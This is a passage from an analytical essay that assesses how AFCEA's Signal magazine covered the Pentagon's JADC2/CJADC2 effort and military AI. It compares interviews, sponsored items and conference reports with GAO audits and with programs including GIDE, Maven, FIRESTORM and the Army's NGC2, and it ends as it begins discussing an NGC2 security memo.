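# Signal Magazine's Coverage of JADC2 and AI in Military Command and Control

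## Signal magazine and the military programs it covered

Signal is the monthly magazine of AFCEA International, an association of people who work in military communications, computing and intelligence, and of companies that sell to them. Since about 2020 the magazine has covered Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), a US Defense Department effort to connect the sensors and weapons of all the armed services. An Air Force aircraft, for instance, could find a target and an Army missile battery could hit it minutes later. Department officials expect artificial intelligence (AI) to do much of the work between those two steps, sorting the data and recommending actions. Signal's articles on JADC2 range from interviews with the generals in charge to items that contractors paid for, and some deserve much more trust than others.

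### AFCEA and its readers

AFCEA and Signal both date from 1946. AFCEA's brochure for prospective members, *Empowering Innovation. Connecting Leaders. Advancing Global Security* (2026), lists more than 30,000 individual members, over 1,700 corporate members and about 140 chapters. The association is a nonprofit, and its press release *SIGNAL Media Wins Multiple APEX Awards for Excellence* (2023) gives its tax status as 501(c)(6), the US category for business leagues and professional associations, not charities. It offers members benefits including "brand exposure to key government buyers and decision-makers". Government and military staff pay no registration fee at its conferences, which helps explain why companies want to attend.

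AFCEA's *2026 Media Planner* (2026), a guide for advertisers, puts Signal's average circulation at 33,500, print and digital combined. It reports that nearly two-thirds of the audience take part in buying decisions. Half of the active-duty military readers are officers, and about a third of the industry readers have retired from the military or government and now do similar work for a private employer. These percentages are rough, because they come from a 2020 survey of members and subscribers that AFCEA was still using six years later to sell advertising space. They still make it fairly clear that Signal writes for people who buy, sell or operate the systems it covers.

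SIGNAL Media's *About SIGNAL* promises "accurate, unbiased and ethical reporting" by an in-house staff of trained journalists, and says that all of them "care deeply about AFCEA and believe in its mission". AFCEA had publicly supported JADC2. In *The Power to Command and Control*, a column for the magazine, Robert Shea, a retired Marine general and then AFCEA's president, argued that the US military needs JADC2 to keep its advantage over rivals such as China, though he also acknowledged obstacles and called the supporting network the project's Achilles' heel. The editorial calendar in AFCEA's *2023 Media Planner* (2023), which tells advertisers the theme of each coming issue, describes JADC2 as "a warfighting necessity". This support suggests that Signal's writers would more naturally ask how to build JADC2 than whether to build it, though it doesn't make any given report false.

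The conferences tie the magazine even more closely to the programs it covers. AFCEA, which owns Signal, organizes the annual TechNet Augusta meeting in Georgia with help from the Army's Cyber Center of Excellence. In August 2026 the center's commander opened the first keynote session and introduced Joseph Welch, the Army's acquisition executive for command and control, who spoke about the Army's current program, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2). SIGNAL Media's *Army Establishes the Way Forward With NGC2 Ecosystem* (2026) reported the speech and disclosed the arrangement at the end.

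### What each kind of article can show

Staff-written interviews are good evidence of what an official was willing to say on the record, and they are most useful when the official admits something awkward. SIGNAL Media's *April 2021* (2021), a contents page, lists an article on JADC2 by two staff writers, Kimberly Underwood and Robert K. Ackerman. In the article, Lt. Gen. Dennis Crall, the Joint Staff's director for command, control and communications, told SIGNAL Media that he found no strategy to anchor the services' work when he arrived. The admission is useful, although Crall had held the post only since the previous November and was describing a problem he had inherited.

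A staff news report can establish more than an interview if it contains facts that others can check. For example, SIGNAL Media reported that the Space Development Agency had chosen two companies to build and operate a 100-satellite relay for JADC2 data. Readers can verify a contract award more easily than a general's confidence in a program.

Conference reports have a weakness as evidence because the speaker chooses the topic and no critic has to be present. One headline in SIGNAL Media's *TechNet Augusta 2026 Coverage* (2026) reads "The U.S. Army's Next Generation Command and Control Is 'Ready,' Leader Says", but such a report can prove only that the leader said so. Even the bad news came from the same speaker, Welch, who told the audience that desert heat had exposed problems with NGC2's power supply. Still, these reports record who made a claim and when. The panelists in SIGNAL Media's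 *JADC2 Begins With Intelligence*, from an AFCEA symposium in May 2021, included the Army's lead for JADC2 and the chief architect of the Air Force and Space Force. Auditors' later findings can be compared with what such people said at the time.

Signal's contributed essays argue for a position, and their writers often have an employer with a stake in it. In *Toward a Stronger Military with Smartest Systems*, Jennifer Napper, a retired Army major general, argued that common standards and internet protocols had made the technology for a joint network ready "today". Signal stated below the essay that she was a vice president in the defense group of the contractor Perspecta. The more useful part of her essay is her account of TRITAC, an earlier program that made the services' tactical communications interoperable but still fell short because not all the services adopted it. Her example is a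 reason not to treat JADC2 as a purely technical problem, and readers can check it without trusting Perspecta.

Companies can also buy content in Signal. At 2026 prices, a two-page magazine article on a topic the company chooses costs $16,500, and is written by a professional writer who interviews the company's own experts. A piece of sponsored content on the website costs $1,900. For $6,825, up from $6,500 in 2023, a Signal journalist interviews a company's executives on video for 20 minutes, and Signal publishes a summary article. AFCEA has also offered conference exhibitors the video and a half-page magazine advertisement together for $12,000, according to its *Exhibitor Discount Package*.

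SIGNAL Media's *Multi-Path Communications at the Tactical Edge for JADC2* closely fits the description of that product. It carries the heading "SIGNAL Executive Video" and summarizes a conversation with Jaime Beere, a vice president at Sigma Defense, and Mark DeVol, vice president of federal sales at Cradlepoint. The two firms had combined their products to send military data over several routes at once, so that a unit stays connected if an enemy cuts one link. Sigma Defense's *Delivering the Promise of CJADC2 with Multi-Path Comms* (2024) identifies the interviewer as Kimberly Underwood, who also co-wrote the Crall article. It is probably safe to infer from the price list that the companies bought the interview, but neither the company's account nor Signal's article mentions a payment, and the text of Signal's article does not include the words "Sponsored Content".

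DeVol's general point holds for links that fail independently, since both will be down at once less often than either one alone. But the links may not fail independently when an enemy is jamming everything in the area. Neither executive offered a test result, a failure rate or the name of a unit using the equipment, so the article is mainly evidence of what their companies wanted to sell.

Other paid items do have a visible label. In SIGNAL Media's *Data Is the Tip of the Spear in CJADC2*, marked as sponsored, an executive of Progress MarkLogic advised that any program involving data should start with the data platform, which is what MarkLogic sells. Under advertising terms issued in February 2026, the publisher must approve such content, and the advertiser then has final approval (SIGNAL Media, 2026). The terms also require a "sponsored" tag on outbound links, but the tag is in the page's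 code, which search engines read but most people never see. The MarkLogic item and the Sigma Defense video are older than these terms, so different rules may have applied to them.

The Signal articles cited here are a selection from several years of the monthly magazine and its website, so they can show that Signal published a particular claim but not how often it did so.

### From sensor to shooter

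*Reimagining Military C2 in the Age of AI* (Shanahan, 2024) starts from the standard definition of command and control, "the exercise of authority and direction by a properly designated commander" over assigned forces. In ordinary use, the term also covers the staff, radios and software through which the commander does this. John Hoehn, an analyst at the US Congressional Research Service, separated these two senses in *Joint All-Domain Command and Control* (2022) as who commands and how. Hoehn worried that AI blurs them. A commander who accepts a machine's recommendation without understanding it still holds the authority, but it is less clear who made the decision.

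The sensor-to-shooter chain, the steps from detecting a target to attacking it, is the part of command and control that matters most for JADC2. For example, a drone's camera might show a missile launcher driving out of a wood.

1. Detect. Something in the picture does not belong to the background. A machine-learning model, meaning software that derives its behavior from training examples, can flag the shape. Rule-based software, in which a programmer has written the conditions out, can flag anything moving above a set speed. An analyst can simply notice it.
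2. Identify. Is it a launcher or a truck, and whose? A trained model can offer a label with a confidence score, and rules can match the vehicle's radio signals against a stored list. A person can overrule both.
3. Locate. The weapon needs coordinates. Software can calculate them from the drone's position and the camera's angle, which is geometry and requires no learning. A trained model might predict where the launcher will go next, and an analyst can check the position against a map.
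4. Pair with a weapon. Rules can strike out every weapon that is out of range or out of ammunition and rank the rest, and a trained model can estimate each one's chance of success. Shea expected AI to weigh availability, priority, desired effect and collateral damage. Staff officers can also do the job by telephone, and Hoehn described coordination between the services' separate plans as often working that way.
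5. Approve. A commander with authority over the chosen weapon considers the law, the orders in force and any civilians nearby. Software can check the coordinates against a list of protected sites.
6. Fire. Software can carry the order and load the coordinates. The crew launches, unless somebody has designed the system to launch by itself.
7. Assess. The drone looks again. A model can compare the images from before and after, a rule can call for another pass if the picture is unclear, and a person decides whether to strike a second time.

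When AI speeds up one step, the whole chain gets shorter only by the time saved in that step. Suppose the seven steps take 1, 5, 1, 10, 20, 2 and 5 minutes, or 44 in all. Software that cuts the pairing step from ten minutes to ten seconds still leaves a chain of about 34 minutes, because the other steps, including approval, take as long as before. Faster pairing at step four also doesn't correct a mistake at step two. If the launcher was really a truck, the software will still choose a weapon to destroy it.

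Hoehn noted that he used "artificial intelligence" and "algorithm" more or less interchangeably. When officials do the same, a statement that AI picked the weapon could refer to a trained model or to a simple ranking formula that a programmer wrote, and the two fail in different ways.

Defense officials have explained the pairing step by comparing it with Uber. The ride-sharing company's software matches riders with drivers by distance, travel time and number of passengers, and JADC2 would match targets with weapons in a similar way. The comparison describes step four quite well but leaves out most of what is difficult about the other steps. Uber's riders send the company their location, while an enemy tries to hide its missile launchers. Uber also relies on mobile phone networks that nobody is trying to jam, and its drivers have all signed up to one dispatcher, while the weapons in a war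 belong to separate commanders. Hoehn reported that skeptical analysts were raising these problems, asking whether a network could survive electronic attack and who would have the authority to decide across the services.

### JADC2 and the service projects

Each service traditionally built its own tactical network, and Army networks could not exchange data with those of the Navy or Air Force. Commanders planned air operations 72 to 96 hours ahead. Defense officials argued that a war against an opponent with long-range missiles, jamming and cyber weapons might leave them hours, minutes or even seconds to decide. They proposed JADC2 to connect sensors from every service in a single network, with AI to help interpret the data.

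Official descriptions of JADC2 differ on what exactly was to be built. A Defense Department news article, *DOD Officials Discuss Advancements in Joint All-Domain Command, Control* (Vergun, 2022), called it "a system being developed" to connect any sensor to any shooter. *CJADC2*, from the department's AI office (CDAO), now describes it as "not a single system" but a set of connected capabilities, and the Joint Staff told Hoehn that it would have no single program or budget line. Crall had already complained that some people used the name narrowly, for a sensor-to-shooter tool (Breaking Defense, 2021). Nobody can test JADC2 as a whole, only particular equipment in a particular place, so a good result from one exercise is little evidence of how the rest performs.

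In 2023, officials began to write CJADC2, adding a C for "combined", the military word for operations with allies. Demarest (2023), in *Why ‘JADC2′ needs yet another ‘C,’ according to Pentagon officials*, found that the Army and Air Force had already used the longer name in a two-year agreement in 2020. Margie Palmieri, the deputy head of the AI office, said that the department wanted the new name to show that it fights alongside allies "all the time", and that every design had to include data sharing with them.

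Each military department has its own contribution to JADC2. The Army's is Project Convergence, a series of field experiments that began in 2020 and in which British and Australian forces participated directly in 2022. The Air Force has the Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS), a collection of cloud services, software and networks that is now part of a larger Department of the Air Force Battle Network. The Navy began Project Overmatch in 2020 to connect its ships, aircraft and uncrewed vessels. Officials told Demarest's publication that they were sharing the project's lessons abroad, hoping to build links with allied forces.

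The services started these projects before the department adopted a joint strategy in May 2021. Crall warned SIGNAL Media that without a common framework the services could find themselves "at odds with each other", each with a network that worked well but could not exchange data with the others.

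## Joint strategy in interviews, panels and essays, compared with audits

When Crall spoke to Signal for its April 2021 issue, the Joint Staff was still drafting the strategy he had found missing. Underwood and Ackerman reported in *Services Choose Independent Paths for JADC2* that he did not want to stop the services' separate work, because he thought each had something the others could use. The Air Force had invested in new radios and gateways and run pilot projects linking sensors to weapons. The Army had connected old and new systems, sometimes without new spending, and the Navy practiced fighting an enemy that had denied it almost all of the radio spectrum.

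Crall worried about timing. Without direction, he said, the services could end up "a year or two from now in some very different kits" that no longer served a common approach. Separate projects are fairly cheap to reconcile while they are prototypes, but much more expensive once thousands of units have equipment built around incompatible formats. Crall thought the department was probably closer to that tipping point than people realized, and that passing it could add years to the work. He still expected the services' efforts to align.

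Crall planned to divide the strategy into lines of effort, about a dozen at first, and to give each sub-objective an "office of primary responsibility", a single organization responsible for it. The services would bid for these roles through the Joint Staff, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would settle some of the harder cases. A cross-functional team from across the department, which Crall described as growing "both in influence and in size", would work out the details.

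The best check on this plan is *Defense Command and Control* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews federal programs for Congress. The auditors worked from December 2022 to April 2025 and met officials from all 11 combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US military operations. They found the services and commands still pursuing their projects largely in isolation. Officials at several commands could not explain how their own work contributed to CJADC2, and some said that the team's documents had not changed how they thought about command and control. Officials knew of no organization working on several of the main obstacles, and CJADC2's leaders told the auditors that these were outside their responsibilities.

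Crall seems to have been right about the danger but too optimistic about the solution. GAO found that the services would probably reach the goal slowly and inefficiently, "if at all", though it did not find that they had passed his tipping point. It also credited the team with an October 2024 document listing 12 functions that CJADC2 systems should perform, such as tracking targets across domains and generating courses of action. The goal had become more modest by then. A senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely saw the original aim of connecting every sensor to every shooter as unrealistic and unhelpful.

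### The data fabric and the partner network

Much of the strategy depended on a data fabric, meaning common rules and services that let separate systems find, read and protect one another's data. For example, an Air Force drone's software might store a target's position in one format while an Army missile battery's software expects another. With a data fabric, the drone's software would list the record in a shared catalog, labeled with its contents and secrecy level. The battery's software could search the catalog, prove it had permission, and receive the position in a form it could read. Analysts currently do much of this by hand. GAO called the method "swivel chair" analysis because people read data on one system's display and type it into another. The fabric was still an early concept when Crall described it to Signal, as he and the department's chief data officer had met to define it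 only that January.

Stuart Whitehead, one of Crall's deputies, made a related argument at the AFCEA panel in May 2021. SIGNAL Media quoted him as saying that the military was moving "from net centricity to data centricity". Roughly, this means that engineers focus first on whether each unit can find and use information, wherever it is stored, more than on the link between two units. Whitehead argued that in a major war, units might lose "reachback", their connection to distant headquarters and data centers, and would have to store and process data themselves. This is a sensible answer to jamming, but it leaves more of the exchange to machines, with fewer people in a position to notice a mismatch. Whitehead acknowledged that the services would need more technical rigor about interoperability than they had shown before.

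Four years later, GAO found that this rigor was still lacking. Many of the interfaces through which one program requests data from another were proprietary or non-standard, which limited what the department could connect, although CDAO officials reported some success in improving them. CDAO had begun work on a data integration layer in 2023 but changed its approach under new leadership, and its officials told the auditors that the department would have no single data repository or integration layer. A data fabric can work without either one, but the owners of many separate systems must follow the same rules, which is harder to arrange than buying software.

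Allies were supposed to be part of the design from the start. Crall described a mission partner environment, linked networks that let countries share selected data during an operation, and promised it would not be "an afterthought or a bolt-on later". Whitehead said planners were confronting questions "that largely we've dodged for years", including how to share intelligence with a coalition.

These questions were still open in 2025. Officials told GAO that a database critical to cooperation among Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States was classified at a level that barred all foreigners from seeing it. The US military also cannot put Australia and Japan in the same data-sharing network if each has a data-sharing agreement with the United States but they have none with each other. Better software can't solve either problem, because fixing the first requires an official with the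 authority to change the classification, and fixing the second requires an agreement between two foreign governments.

### Abadie on AI

Col. Andre Abadie, the Army's lead for JADC2 and Project Convergence, said the most about AI at the May 2021 panel. When Army officials write requirements for a system, they usually know how many they want to buy. Abadie doubted this would work for AI. He expected a given tool to perform best at a particular echelon, or level of command, and thought the Army could find the right one only by experimenting at enough levels. For instance, a model that ranks targets might do well at a corps headquarters with powerful servers and reports from many sensors, but badly in a company with one drone and a weak radio link. Abadie offered no results, but the Army could test his idea in the field, unlike a general prediction that AI will speed up decisions.

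Abadie also proposed an "AI common operational picture", a version of the shared display that shows where friendly and enemy forces are. Algorithms would keep building it in the background, because users have different priorities and intelligence needs. The Army has so many devices that he wanted units to process data locally and pass on only the minimum that the picture required. This would reduce the load on radio links, but commanders would not see whatever was filtered out. Signal's report of the panel doesn't cover how anyone would notice an important omission.

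Abadie called the phrase "sensor to shooter" trite and suggested "sensor to shooter to sensor", done at machine speed. He presumably meant that sensors would check the target again immediately after a strike and that the result would inform the next decision. The panel's moderator, Lewis Shepherd, called this a "whole new paradigm", which is probably too generous, since armies already check the damage after a strike and the new part would be the speed.

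Shepherd was more critical about intelligence. He told Signal there had been no "frank discussion yet" about how much more JADC2 would demand of the Defense Intelligence Agency and MARS, the agency's replacement for an older military intelligence database. Whitehead had just said at the same event that JADC2 begins with intelligence.

### Money and adoption

Whitehead told the audience that JADC2 had no department-level budget. "I have a great argument, but I don't have any money," he said. He hoped to pay for the work by closing duplicate networks, though he conceded that closing things down can cost money. He thought earlier programs had failed partly because the department and the services disagreed about the goals. He expected JADC2 to do better because everyone was now working together.

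The history in Napper's essay is a reason to doubt this. She began with the forward observers of the Second World War, who accompanied the infantry and sent target positions back to the artillery. She presented TRITAC (Tri-Service Tactical Communications) as a later attempt at something similar, which failed for lack of adoption rather than technology. She gave no dates or figures, so the essay alone can't establish that lack of adoption was the main cause. If she is right, though, agreement at the planning stage is weak evidence that a service will later spend its own money on a shared system.

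Napper was still optimistic about JADC2, arguing that it could connect existing systems without retiring them. That would also mean a good deal of integration work for contractors such as her employer, Perspecta. To avoid another TRITAC, she wanted specialists in cyber and electronic warfare to help write the standards and interfaces. This might well improve the standards, but it would not require anyone to use them.

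GAO's findings support her account of the past more than her optimism. The auditors warned that services short of money might fund their own capabilities before joint ones. They also cited an earlier review that found several weapons programs had not taken full advantage of open designs, partly because the department gave them too little incentive. Whitehead had asked for incentive funds in 2021 for much the same reason. Larger sums followed. Demarest (2024), in *Pentagon achieves ‘minimum viable’ version of CJADC2, Hicks says*, reported that the department's fiscal 2024 budget plan included $1.4 billion for CJADC2, and the department requested a similar amount for 2025. But GAO found no framework to guide these investments or track what they achieved.

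### The Global Information Dominance Experiments

The most concrete progress came from the Global Information Dominance Experiments (GIDE). The commands responsible for defending North America ran the early events, and all 11 combatant commands collaborated on the third, according to Air University. *DoD Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office Hosts Global Information Dominance Experiments* (Dietlin, 2023) announced that CDAO had relaunched the series with the Joint Staff in January 2023. About every three months, participants tried to solve a specific problem by combining available data in new ways. They used live data on operational networks, which makes the results more informative than those of a laboratory demonstration.

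Some of what they learned had little to do with AI. In Breaking Defense's *How GIDE grows* (2024), Col. Matthew Strohmeyer, the Air Force officer in charge, said that when the team tried to build a global plan from the regional commands' proposals, staff officers had to spend hundreds of hours gathering slides, emails and notes from video calls. The team spent much of the time between the sixth and seventh events designing a simpler procedure. At the sixth event, in the summer of 2023, the Americans looked at their British colleagues' screens and discovered that the British could not see the data. The two countries were sharing it by the eighth event.

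That same summer, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks told CDAO to deliver a "minimum viable capability" for CJADC2 by the end of the year. The phrase adapts a software term for a basic version that developers release early so that they can improve it quickly with real users. In February 2024, Hicks announced that the capability was "real and ready now", with low latency and high reliability. For security reasons she would not say where it was or what it was for, so outsiders could not check her description.

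Her own officials described the achievement more modestly the next day, according to DefenseScoop's *What's next for the new CJADC2 minimum viable capability*. Craig Martell, then the head of CDAO, said it covered only the first group of uses his office had tackled. Strohmeyer said combatant commands and the Joint Staff were already using it in real operations, but that temporary government funding kept him from delivering it at the scale he wanted.

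GAO later published some results. Central Command, which covers the Middle East, reported that it could identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours after adopting methods from a GIDE event. CDAO also connected two large data systems, so planners could immediately see whether a proposed course of action would run into supply problems. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which runs its own series of experiments, had processed 55 targets a day during a real operation, and its officials believed advanced AI could raise this to 5,000.

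The last number is a forecast, about 90 times what the corps had done. Central Command's tenfold increase is its own estimate, and GAO published neither the starting figure nor any measure of how many targets people or software had identified correctly. The logistics result is more modest and easier to believe, because planners can see whether two systems are connected, and some other commands have adopted the same tool. However, corps officials said the lack of written guidelines made it hard for similar organizations to repeat what the corps had done.

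### Two proposed remedies

GAO recommended that the department create a framework to guide investments and measure progress, share lessons from its experiments, and identify and address the main obstacles. In a March 2025 reply signed by Palmieri, which GAO printed, the department accepted the second and third recommendations. It partly accepted the first, arguing that its existing reviews of the whole CJADC2 portfolio could serve the same purpose. GAO agreed that they largely could, if they included clear guidance and a way to track progress. The department also admitted in the reply that it had no central repository for CJADC2 lessons. GAO lists all three recommendations as open on its web page for the audit.

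Seraphin wrote *Integrated by Mission—Federated for Execution* with researchers at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, and a colleague at the National Defense Industrial Association. The paper argued that the department's mistake was to confuse integrating its forces with connecting their networks. Two units can have a perfect radio link and still lack a shared plan, supplies or protection. The paper proposed starting with a particular mission, such as one sensor-to-shooter chain, and letting operators and engineers work out how to combine the systems they already have. The necessary interfaces would emerge from that work. It warned that setting standards from the top "could take decades to realize a single kill chain".

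GIDE offers some support for this view, since its clearest gains came from specific problems. But each mission team could build its own connections, leaving the department with dozens that don't fit together. Crall had the same worry on a larger scale. The authors expected teams to reuse parts from one mission in the next, but that depends on the open, modular designs that GAO found programs were neglecting. Their preference for spreading the work among many companies also suits an industry association. Still, the two remedies are partly compatible, because the department could use GAO's framework to measure how many missions work and let the people who carry them out choose the method.

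### Control of CJADC2 in 2026

The department has since moved toward a common product. CDAO says it provides governance standards and keeps requirements, money and purchasing aligned. The office now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, a change one of its officials welcomed in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). In November 2026 the department renamed it the Super Intelligence Office, and Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) relayed an assurance that existing programs would continue. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that experts responded by urging the office to publish more about its work, as CDAO had done.

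The plan centers on the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir that combines data from many sources and speeds up targeting. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make it a program of record, with its own stable funding, by the end of September. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026) reported a request for more than $2 billion in the budget line that pays for Maven and related software, up from about $240 million the year before. Whitehead's successors will be well funded if Congress agrees. Officials wrote that the increase would take joint command and control beyond "fragmented deployments", which is similar to how GAO described the problem.

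It is less clear who will be in charge. DefenseScoop's *DOD maps out plan for new enterprise command-and-control program office, C2 suite* cited anonymous sources for a plan to put Maven and related tools under one new office, and the department would not confirm the plan. By August a new Maven director, Col. Molly Solsbury, was leading related work, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026). An official declined to say whether every combatant command could use the latest tools.

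Maven has spread. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a senior official who said that the number of users had doubled since January, during the conflict with Iran. Cameron Stanley, the head of CDAO, credited the system with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Stanley's office runs the program, and a count of strikes doesn't show how many hit the right target or would have happened without Maven. The growth in users is better evidence of adoption, which TRITAC lacked, according to Napper. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that, according to Stanley's office, Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems.

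Officials from several organizations had already warned GAO that the department could become unable to switch vendors for key capabilities without great cost. They cited CDAO's experiments, which used AI software from one contractor that GAO did not name. The department has raised the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract from $480 million to nearly $1.3 billion. If every command comes to depend on Maven, the services may avoid the divergence that Crall feared, but Palantir will have strong bargaining power when the contract ends in 2029.

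## Army field trials, from FIRESTORM to Next Generation Command and Control

The Army tested its own sensor-to-shooter chain at the first Project Convergence, in 2020. More than 500 people took part, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Army’s Ambitious Demo Links Weapons On Future Battlefield*. They worked for six weeks at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, ending on September 23 with a live-fire demonstration for reporters and senior officials. Signal's *Artificial Intelligence Helps Define Army’s Future* draws on a briefing that day by Army generals, who volunteered several failures in their own project.

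### Project Convergence 2020

Brig. Gen. Ross Coffman, who led the Army's work on new combat vehicles, described several uses of AI at Yuma to reporters. Ground robots and small drones mapped the terrain together and sent the map over the network. Software conducted ground reconnaissance and reported what its sensors found, and machine-learning models learned to recognize types of enemy forces. Coffman was most enthusiastic about FIRESTORM, a decision aid that recommends a weapon for each target.

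C4ISRNET's *The Army just conducted a massive test of its battlefield artificial intelligence* (2020) describes one engagement. Satellites in low orbit photographed the battleground, and a ground station in Washington state received the images. There, a program named Prometheus combined the sensor data and picked out a target. The target appeared on the operators' digital map, and FIRESTORM recommended a long-range cannon. The operators agreed, and the cannon fired at the target from 40 kilometers.

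In this chain, people had to approve each target after the software had found and located it, and confirm the weapon's release after the software had chosen the weapon. The first check might catch that a supposed missile launcher is a truck, and the second that the shell would land near a village. Breaking Defense's *A Slew To A Kill* pointed out that artillery crews never see what they are shooting at. The first approval is therefore only as good as the sensor's picture. Prometheus was still becoming more accurate, and operators sometimes sent a drone to check what it had found.

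Some of the AI performed poorly. Officials described the target recognition for air defense as "brittle", a word engineers use for a model that does well on data like its training examples and badly when conditions change, but they gave no error rate. The network was a bigger problem. Coffman said his team had pushed it to its limits and learned that it was "not going to be sufficient to scale". Gen. James McConville, the Army's chief of staff, said it was basically the network the Army was designing for a single brigade, and that nobody had meant it to work over such distances. Gen. John Murray, the head of Army Futures Command, denied that the network was the weak link and called it "the backbone of everything we're doing". It could easily have been both, since FIRESTORM can't recommend a weapon for a target if the data on that target doesn't reach it.

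In *Lessons learned*, Roque (2020), who watched the demonstration for the defense publisher Janes, describes seeing "multiple misfires" over several hours. Tension then rose, and people began to ask whether the network was to blame. Signal's article covers the network's limits but not the misfires. Neither outlet reported how many engagements the Army attempted, so readers can't work out how often the chain succeeded.

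### How FIRESTORM chose a weapon

Signal returned to FIRESTORM the next year in an interview with its program manager, Ketula Patel, of the Army's Armament Center in New Jersey. AFCEA's *FIRESTORM AI System Prepares for Joint Role* (2021) describes the system's main steps. If a drone reports an enemy vehicle behind a hill, for example, FIRESTORM plots the report and the positions of friendly units on One World Terrain, the Army's digital model of the ground. The model would show that the hill blocks a direct shot from a nearby tank.

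FIRESTORM then works through a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer determines the next, such as whether a howitzer is in range and whether its shell would cross the path of a friendly helicopter. The program recommends the weapon it reaches at the end of a branch, and an operator can accept it with a few clicks. It also tracks which weapon has which target, so that two batteries don't fire at the same vehicle. C4ISRNET reported that operators would otherwise have to sort this out by telephone.

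Patel told Signal that FIRESTORM had only one "decision node" in 2020 and would have many more in 2021. If she meant a point where the decision tree branches, as is usual, the 2020 version chose a weapon with a single test. That is hard to reconcile with C4ISRNET's description of a program that considered terrain, available weapons, distance and the number of other threats, so she may have meant something broader. Signal's 2020 article had credited the choice of weapon to "machine learning technology", but engineers can either train a decision tree on data or write one by hand, and Patel didn't specify which her team had done. It is quite possible that FIRESTORM, the most celebrated AI at Yuma, was a set of hand-written rules.

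### From 20 minutes to 32 seconds

Signal reported that earlier technology took almost 20 minutes and FIRESTORM took 32 seconds, which makes it about 37 times faster. But the article first describes this interval as the time needed "to relay data back to warfighters" and later as "the decision-making time". These could be very different, because a commander might receive the data in 32 seconds and then spend ten minutes deciding. If the 32 seconds covers the whole decision, both human approvals had to fit within it, so neither person had long to look.

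Other outlets gave 20 seconds, which would make the chain 60 times faster. C4ISRNET defined the interval as the time from when a sensor collects data to when someone orders a weapon to engage. It attributed the number to Army officials and added that the time depended on network quality and how many times the data had to be passed along. Fox News reported "as little as 20-seconds in some cases". Roque described 20 seconds as a goal that the Army had "seemingly achieved", although the events were sometimes too fast to follow. Coffman told Breaking Defense only that the time had fallen from "tens of minutes to seconds", because his team was still collecting data for an exact figure.

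The cannon engagement allows a rough check of the 20- and 32-second figures. C4ISRNET reported that the operators identified the target and sent the order in less time than the shell then spent in the air. A shell probably needs more than a minute to travel 40 kilometers, so the report is consistent with either figure. However, the operators' time excludes the earlier steps in which the satellite took its pictures and Prometheus processed them.

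The Army probably did show that the chain could run in well under a minute on prepared scenarios when the network was working. The ratio of 37 is much less well supported, because it depends equally on the 20-minute figure, and none of these accounts gives the unit that took that long or the number of targets it was handling. Soldiers had also not yet tried FIRESTORM. AFCEA's *Soldiers and Commanders to Assess FIRESTORM AI Technology* (2021) reported that they would first do so that autumn at Project Convergence, in New Mexico and Arizona.

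Speed is also easier to measure than the quality of the recommendations. A program that always recommended the nearest gun would be very fast but often wrong. Patel argued that FIRESTORM's other great benefit was finding the best weapon for a target instead of any available one, but she acknowledged that "we don't have quantified data" to show it. Her team planned to run simulations in fiscal 2022 and score the program's choices.

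It isn't clear what happened to FIRESTORM after that. In October 2022 an Army general told reporters that two sensor-to-shooter algorithms from the 2021 exercise would become programs of record, but he declined to describe them. FIRESTORM fits that description, but DefenseScoop's *Army planning to transition two AI algorithms to programs of record* (2022) doesn't name it. In *Armaments Center’s zero-defect culture embraces Agile and other modern software development approaches*, Arnold, Hardin and colleagues (2026) surveyed the software of the center that built FIRESTORM. They included the Artillery Execution Suite, a newer program for running artillery missions, but not FIRESTORM. The Army may have dropped FIRESTORM, or engineers may have reused parts of it under another name.

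### What AI does inside NGC2

The Artillery Execution Suite is now part of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), which is replacing the Army's separate systems for artillery, logistics and airspace. Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, whose 4th Infantry Division tested the prototype, described its four layers in AFCEA's *The U.S. Army’s Next Generation Command and Control Is ‘Ready,’ Leader Says* (2026). The transport layer consists of radios and other links. The infrastructure layer brings the different feeds together, and the data layer makes them available to the fourth layer, the applications that soldiers use. An artillery officer and a supply officer could then look at the same record of how many shells a battery has left.

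Anduril, a defense technology company, built the 4th Division's version with Palantir and others, while Lockheed Martin worked on a parallel version with the 25th Infantry Division. In June 2026 the Army chose Anduril to lead a common data layer that uses Anduril's Lattice software and Palantir's Foundry, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026).

AI was a fairly small part of the early prototype. The 4th Division tested NGC2 in a series of live-fire exercises called Ivy Sting, and AI target recognition first appeared in the second of them, in the autumn of 2025. According to Breaking Defense's *‘That’s a tank’* (2025), the team spent a week training models on "hulks", old vehicles that soldiers shoot at on the range. When a model recognized a tank, it generated a fire mission for a person to review. Ellis expected this to make the division faster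 but could not say by how much. The system was good at identifying one kind of target but could not yet tell several apart. A model trained on wrecks from one range may also do much worse with camouflaged vehicles moving elsewhere.

*Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* (Heininger, 2025) gave the Army's own summary that December. Models reviewed sensor data and nominated targets, and the commander decided whether to order a fire mission. AI could also help staff officers sort through information from many systems. But Heininger began by conceding that there were no algorithms in foxholes "yet". Col. Chris Anderson, who managed the Army's data and AI projects, explained that computing power and storage are almost unlimited at a strategic headquarters but scarce at the front. Abadie had raised this difficulty in 2021 when he proposed testing each AI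 tool at several levels of command.

### The security memo

On September 5, 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorizing the prototype, had already signed a memo warning of a more basic problem, "critical deficiencies in fundamental security controls". Pomerleau broke the story for Breaking Defense in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg on October 3, gives more details.

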